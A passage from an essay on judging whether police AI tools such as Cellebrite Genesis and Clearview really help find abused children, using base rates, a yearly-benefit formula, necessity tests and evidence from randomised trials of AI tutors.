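These numbers are illustrative, but 85 per cent is not absurdly high. Police solve some cases while using a useless tool, and a seller with many customers can pick from many cases. More than 800 people had early access to Cellebrite's Genesis. If each of them had used a worthless product on one case, and one case in 100 had been about to be solved anyway, the company would have had eight success stories to choose from.

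On the same figures, a tool without a story has only a 12.5 per cent chance of working, so a missing story is much more informative than a good one.

The story still proves that success is possible, which matters when critics say that a tool cannot work at all. Some stories deserve far more weight than this example suggests because an ineffective tool would rarely produce them, as when a face search identifies a child in a file that specialists had given up on. If 60 per cent of effective tools and 10 per cent of ineffective ones could produce a case like that, hearing about it should raise the chief's confidence that the tool is effective from 30 to 72 per cent.

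### From one case to a yearly benefit

To get from a single case to the value of a tool, a buyer needs five numbers:

> Yearly flagship benefit = uses per year × share of use × (success rate with the tool − success rate without it) × value of a success

Suppose a police force runs 10,000 face searches a year, and 500 of them (5 per cent) are for missing or abused children. Officers find the child in 150 of those cases (30 per cent) and would have found the child in 100 (20 per cent) without the software. The benefit is then 50 more children found a year, although a brochure could truthfully say that the software had helped to find 150.

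The formula is useful even without an agreed monetary value for finding a child. A buyer can express the result as 50 children found and compare it with what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

A low share of use does not reduce the flagship benefit. If the force ran another 9,500 searches for shoplifters, the share would fall from 5 per cent to 2.6, but the software would still find the same 50 additional children. The harm from other uses and from errors would grow, however. If one in 1,000 of the original 9,500 other searches led officers to arrest an innocent person, there would be nine or ten wrongful arrests a year, and the extra searches would double that number.

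Other uses have benefits too, such as solved robberies. They belong in the account, but with their own success rates and their own value.

### Between 6 and 91 per cent

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada linked about 6 per cent of the RCMP's 521 logged Clearview searches to identifying abused children. Roughly another 9 per cent were apparently tests and searches for suspects. The other 85 per cent remain unexplained, so the full share made to identify abused children is unknown.

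The flagship share was between 6 per cent, if none of the unexplained searches were for abused children, and 91 per cent, if all of them were. That is between 33 and about 474 searches. If one in 20 of those searches identified a child whom the police would not have identified otherwise, the benefit would be between about two and 24 children.

A critic can quote the 6 per cent and a supporter can assume a figure near 91 per cent without either contradicting the evidence. Taking the midpoint would not help, because nothing makes the middle of the range more likely than the ends.

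Missing records, rather than the technology, prevent a verdict here. Clearview's system logged every search, but nobody recorded the reason for each one, which would have taken an officer a few seconds. Even a perfect log of reasons would show only what share of searches served the flagship use case, and the force would still need to know what the searches had achieved.

### Applying the questions to Genesis

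The best-supported claim for Genesis is that it listed 16 unidentified victims within 15 minutes in the Louisiana grooming case. This is one success, and Cellebrite has not published how many cases customers have run through Genesis, how many of those involved children, or how often investigators would have found the same victims without it.

In another story, published in August 2026, Cellebrite (2026) described how investigators arrested a student who had threatened a school shooting, put his phone data into Genesis, and within five prompts identified a second student, across the country, who was plotting a similar attack. If this account is accurate, using Genesis may have saved lives. But police would have read the arrested student's messages anyway, so the benefit depends on how much sooner they found the second student with Genesis and whether an attack was close.

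The more persuasive stories are those in which people had already looked and found nothing. In one, Genesis found information that a first manual review of a suspect's device had missed, which gave police grounds to arrest an accused child predator after a year-long investigation. In another, from an October announcement by Cellebrite (2026), it found a murder suspect's confession in two years of recorded jail calls. The failed manual review gives some idea of what would have happened without the tool, though the first reviewers may have been short of time or looking for something else.

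The October announcement also says that investigators at the same sheriff's office find nearly eight times as much relevant evidence with Genesis, but it does not explain how this was measured. The extra evidence may add little to a case if it proves the same point as a message investigators already had.

One corporate case resembles a test with known answers. According to Cellebrite (2026), the advisory firm Interpath had spent months working out who was involved in possible wrongdoing around a cancelled share offering, and Genesis produced the same information in minutes. This is a good sign, but it is one case that a satisfied customer chose to talk about, and Cellebrite does not report whether Genesis also implicated anyone innocent.

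Better evidence may be within reach. Cellebrite says the system logs every query and action with the user's identity and the time. A log like that can show how much officers use Genesis, but it may not record why, or how the case ended. The following records would settle most of the argument:

- The number of cases run through Genesis, by type of crime, and how many involved children.
- For each child abuse case, the victims investigators confirmed, the people Genesis listed wrongly, and any victims it missed who came to light later.
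- What investigators had already found by hand, and the hours they spent with and without Genesis, including checking.
- How many of the victims were still in danger, and when police reached them.
- How often officers searched beyond the terms of a warrant. Genesis has a setting that prevents this, but officers can choose whether to use it.

Agencies would probably have to publish these figures themselves, because Cellebrite says it does not keep its customers' data. They could release totals without identifying a victim or warning a suspect.

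### What happened when researchers tested AI tutors

An AI product's benefit can be measured, even when the product comes with an appealing promise about children. AI tutors, for example, are promoted as a personal teacher for every child. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested that promise. One found a gain, one found little effect and one found a loss.

Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms. Half the classrooms, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini tutor in half of their lessons for eight weeks, and the rest had ordinary lessons. Students with the tutor gained an extra 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The true effect could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

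Google was testing its own product, which is a reason for caution. But it had registered its plan in advance, so it could not quietly change what counted as success. An outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. The researchers also reported an unwelcome result, that students who were already good at maths gained the most.

The second trial, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), ran for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. It compared students who used Khan Academy's practice software and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with students who had their usual remedial lessons. The gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for the same software without the AI.

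Limited use may explain this. The usage logs show that almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student sent it messages in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A demonstration with one curious student would have shown what the tutor could do, but not how little most students would use it.

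In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organisation's founder, wanted to "anchor on" a different number from the same study. He chose 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. He explained what the figure meant, and it is a reasonable estimate for students who stay in the programme. A school deciding whether to assign its struggling students to the software should expect the smaller gain. Oreopoulos and Low also describe a "5 percent problem" across educational software, where the best results often come from a small minority who choose to use the product heavily.

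*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial at the University of Maryland with 2,379 students and 30 instructors. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with access to an AI tutor than in other sections of the same course. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations, but the evidence for it was weaker.

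There is reason to doubt this result. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 per cent of the students with access opened the tutor, and that only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students instead of giving them direct answers. If the whole loss had come from those 15 per cent, their scores would have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1 per cent. Access may have changed how instructors taught or how other students behaved, but chance differences between the 30 instructors seem a more likely explanation.

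Other experiments have also had mixed results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, measured mostly in supervised paper exams. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews one experiment in which guided use of AI raised scores by 0.86 standard deviations and unguided use did almost nothing, and another in which neither helped. How teachers set up the tool seems to matter a lot. For the same reason, it is probably too broad to ask whether facial recognition works.

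Police could run trials like these. If a force has enough licences or trained staff for only half its cases, it can choose that half by lottery. A lottery would deny some victims a tool that might help them, but some cases would have to wait anyway, and every case could get the tool after two weeks if investigators were still stuck.

The larger difficulty is that a single force may have few child abuse cases a year. Researchers would need about 300 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20 to 30 per cent. The roughly 300 agencies that had early access to Genesis could have filled both groups by supplying two cases each.

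### Tests of necessity and proportionality

Courts, regulators and researchers have written tests for when the police may use an intrusive tool. Most cover whether the purpose is important, whether the tool is necessary for it, and whether the intrusion is proportionate. A Canadian test comes from court rulings on police powers. Negri and colleagues summarise two others, from the World Economic Forum and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and add their own for live facial recognition.

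| Test | Importance | Necessity | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian common law | How much does this police duty matter to the public? | Is it necessary to interfere with people's liberty? | How far does it interfere with liberty and privacy? |
| World Economic Forum | Which crimes justify the search? | Have the police considered alternatives? | Is the collection of images limited in place and time? |
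| EU proposal of 2021 | How serious, likely and widespread is the harm if police don't use the system? | Is it strictly necessary for a listed purpose? | What are the consequences for everyone's rights? |
| Negri and colleagues | How much harm could follow if police don't find the person? | Would patrols or ordinary cameras be enough? | How many people pass the cameras, and where? |

A flagship case shows that the tool is used for an important purpose. Protecting a child from abuse is about as important as police work gets, however well the tool works. The case is much weaker evidence that the tool is necessary, because that depends on what the police could have done without it. Accounts of the case also usually leave out the intrusion on everyone else.

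In draft guidance, the Canadian privacy commissioner says that police need a specific reason based on evidence to use facial recognition, not just a belief that it is "useful" or a general appeal to public safety. Of the four tests, the Canadian one, as the commissioner applies it, comes closest to asking for proof of the benefit, but the commissioner does not ask for a success rate with and without the tool.

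Negri and colleagues set out four options for judging necessity: do nothing, send officers, have people watch ordinary cameras, or use facial recognition. A face search should usually be compared with sending officers or having people watch cameras. Sellers prefer to compare their product with doing nothing, which makes almost any tool look necessary.

A test also has to come before the purchase. The RCMP began using Clearview in October 2019 but did not start the checklist for deciding whether it needed a privacy assessment until March 2020. It finished the checklist in June, and Clearview left Canada in July. Because the force had no records for most of the searches, it could not show that they had been part of its police duties, which is the first requirement of the Canadian test.

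### The cost of wrongly rejecting a tool

If sellers of good and bad tools both use manipulative advertising, the advertising is hardly evidence that a tool is bad. Critics therefore can't conclude that a product is a fraud just because its seller exploits children's suffering. The calculation about the police chief applies here too, and a chief who started at 30 per cent should still be near 30 per cent after seeing a tasteless advertisement.

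Delay can also harm victims. Jim Hill, the New Jersey laboratory head, said in a statement published by Cellebrite that in cases involving juveniles "time is a critical factor". Hill was endorsing a product, but his point is plainly right. Clearview stopped serving Canada while the privacy commissioner was investigating it. If the Canadian officer who called Clearview the biggest breakthrough in a decade was right, its withdrawal probably left some abused children unidentified for longer. Nobody has counted those children or the ones the software had helped.

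The commissioner had found that Clearview collected its photos illegally, and was still entitled to enforce the law. A benefit to some children does not automatically justify collecting photos of millions of other people without consent. But someone who wants to ban a tool should admit that the ban may have victims, and try to estimate how many.

Buying a useless tool also harms people, because the money could have paid for something else. Suppose a tool has a 32 per cent chance of helping a police force find 50 more children a year, and otherwise does nothing. For the same money, the force could hire investigators who would find 10 more children a year. The table shows the average result of each option over five years if many forces faced the same choice.

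| What the force does | Additional children found in five years, on average |
|---|---|
| Rejects the tool and hires investigators | 50 |
| Buys the tool for all five years | 80 |
| Tries the tool on half its cases for six months, then keeps it or hires investigators | About 107 |

The numbers are invented, and the table leaves out any harm to innocent people. It also assumes that six months is long enough to find out whether the tool works. Still, the force does better by buying the tool than by rejecting it, even though the tool probably doesn't work, because the possible gain is so large. Running a trial is better still. On average, it helps about four fewer children in the first six months than using the tool on every case, but it saves the force from paying for a useless product for years.

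The more harm a tool can do during a trial, the better the evidence needs to be before the trial starts. Trying Genesis on phones that police have already seized under a warrant exposes few new people to a search. A trial of message scanning on everyone's phones needs much better evidence, because it would expose the whole population from the first day and, if the crime is rare enough, most of the classifier's flags would be wrong.

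### Approving a tool without relying on the story

A police force can try a promising tool without approving every possible use of it. The RCMP came close to this in March 2020, when it limited facial recognition to identifying abused children and to imminent threats to life. A senior officer had to approve each request, and every use had to be reported to headquarters. The force also put all its Clearview accounts under central management and set up an audit of how officers used them. If it had done this in October 2019, it could probably have answered the commissioner's questions quickly.

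Whoever runs a narrow trial of this kind should state in advance what would count as success, as Google did in Sierra Leone. Otherwise a seller can wait for the results and promote whichever number looks best. Setting the standard in advance also protects a good product from critics who keep changing it.

Trials of AI have to be quick because the products change fast. Google replaced the model behind its tutor six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial, and students continued with the new one. The Maryland tutor ran on GPT-4o, which was already old when the results appeared. Khan Academy has redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically because students were not asking for help. A disappointing result from two years ago may therefore understate how well the current version works, and a good result may no longer hold, because an update can introduce new errors.

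For that reason an approval should have an expiry date, set for soon after the trial's results are due. This makes a tool easier to drop, as with Austin's number plate cameras, but it should also make a tool easier to accept, since an unsure council can approve it for a year. But a useful tool could lapse because of political deadlock, as Section 702 did. A short automatic extension while the council considers published results would reduce that risk.

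A police force could publish figures from its search logs without releasing the names in them. Every three months, it could report the number of searches for each purpose, along with how many produced a lead, how many leads were wrong and how many cases they changed. Criminals would learn almost nothing from this. Officers might still type "missing child" when searching for another reason, so an outside auditor should compare a random sample of entries with the case files.

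Separate approval for each use is the hardest of these rules to keep, because every new request will seem small. A force that wants to extend a child protection tool to burglary should fill in the formula again with figures for burglary. The extension may well be justified, since reading a burglar's phone under a warrant intrudes on few people and the tool may save a lot of time.

The rule needs an exception for emergencies. When a child has been missing for two hours, officers should not have to wait for a council meeting to try a tool they already own. They should have to record what they did and why, and someone outside the investigation should read that record within a few days, because it is easy to claim an emergency that did not exist.
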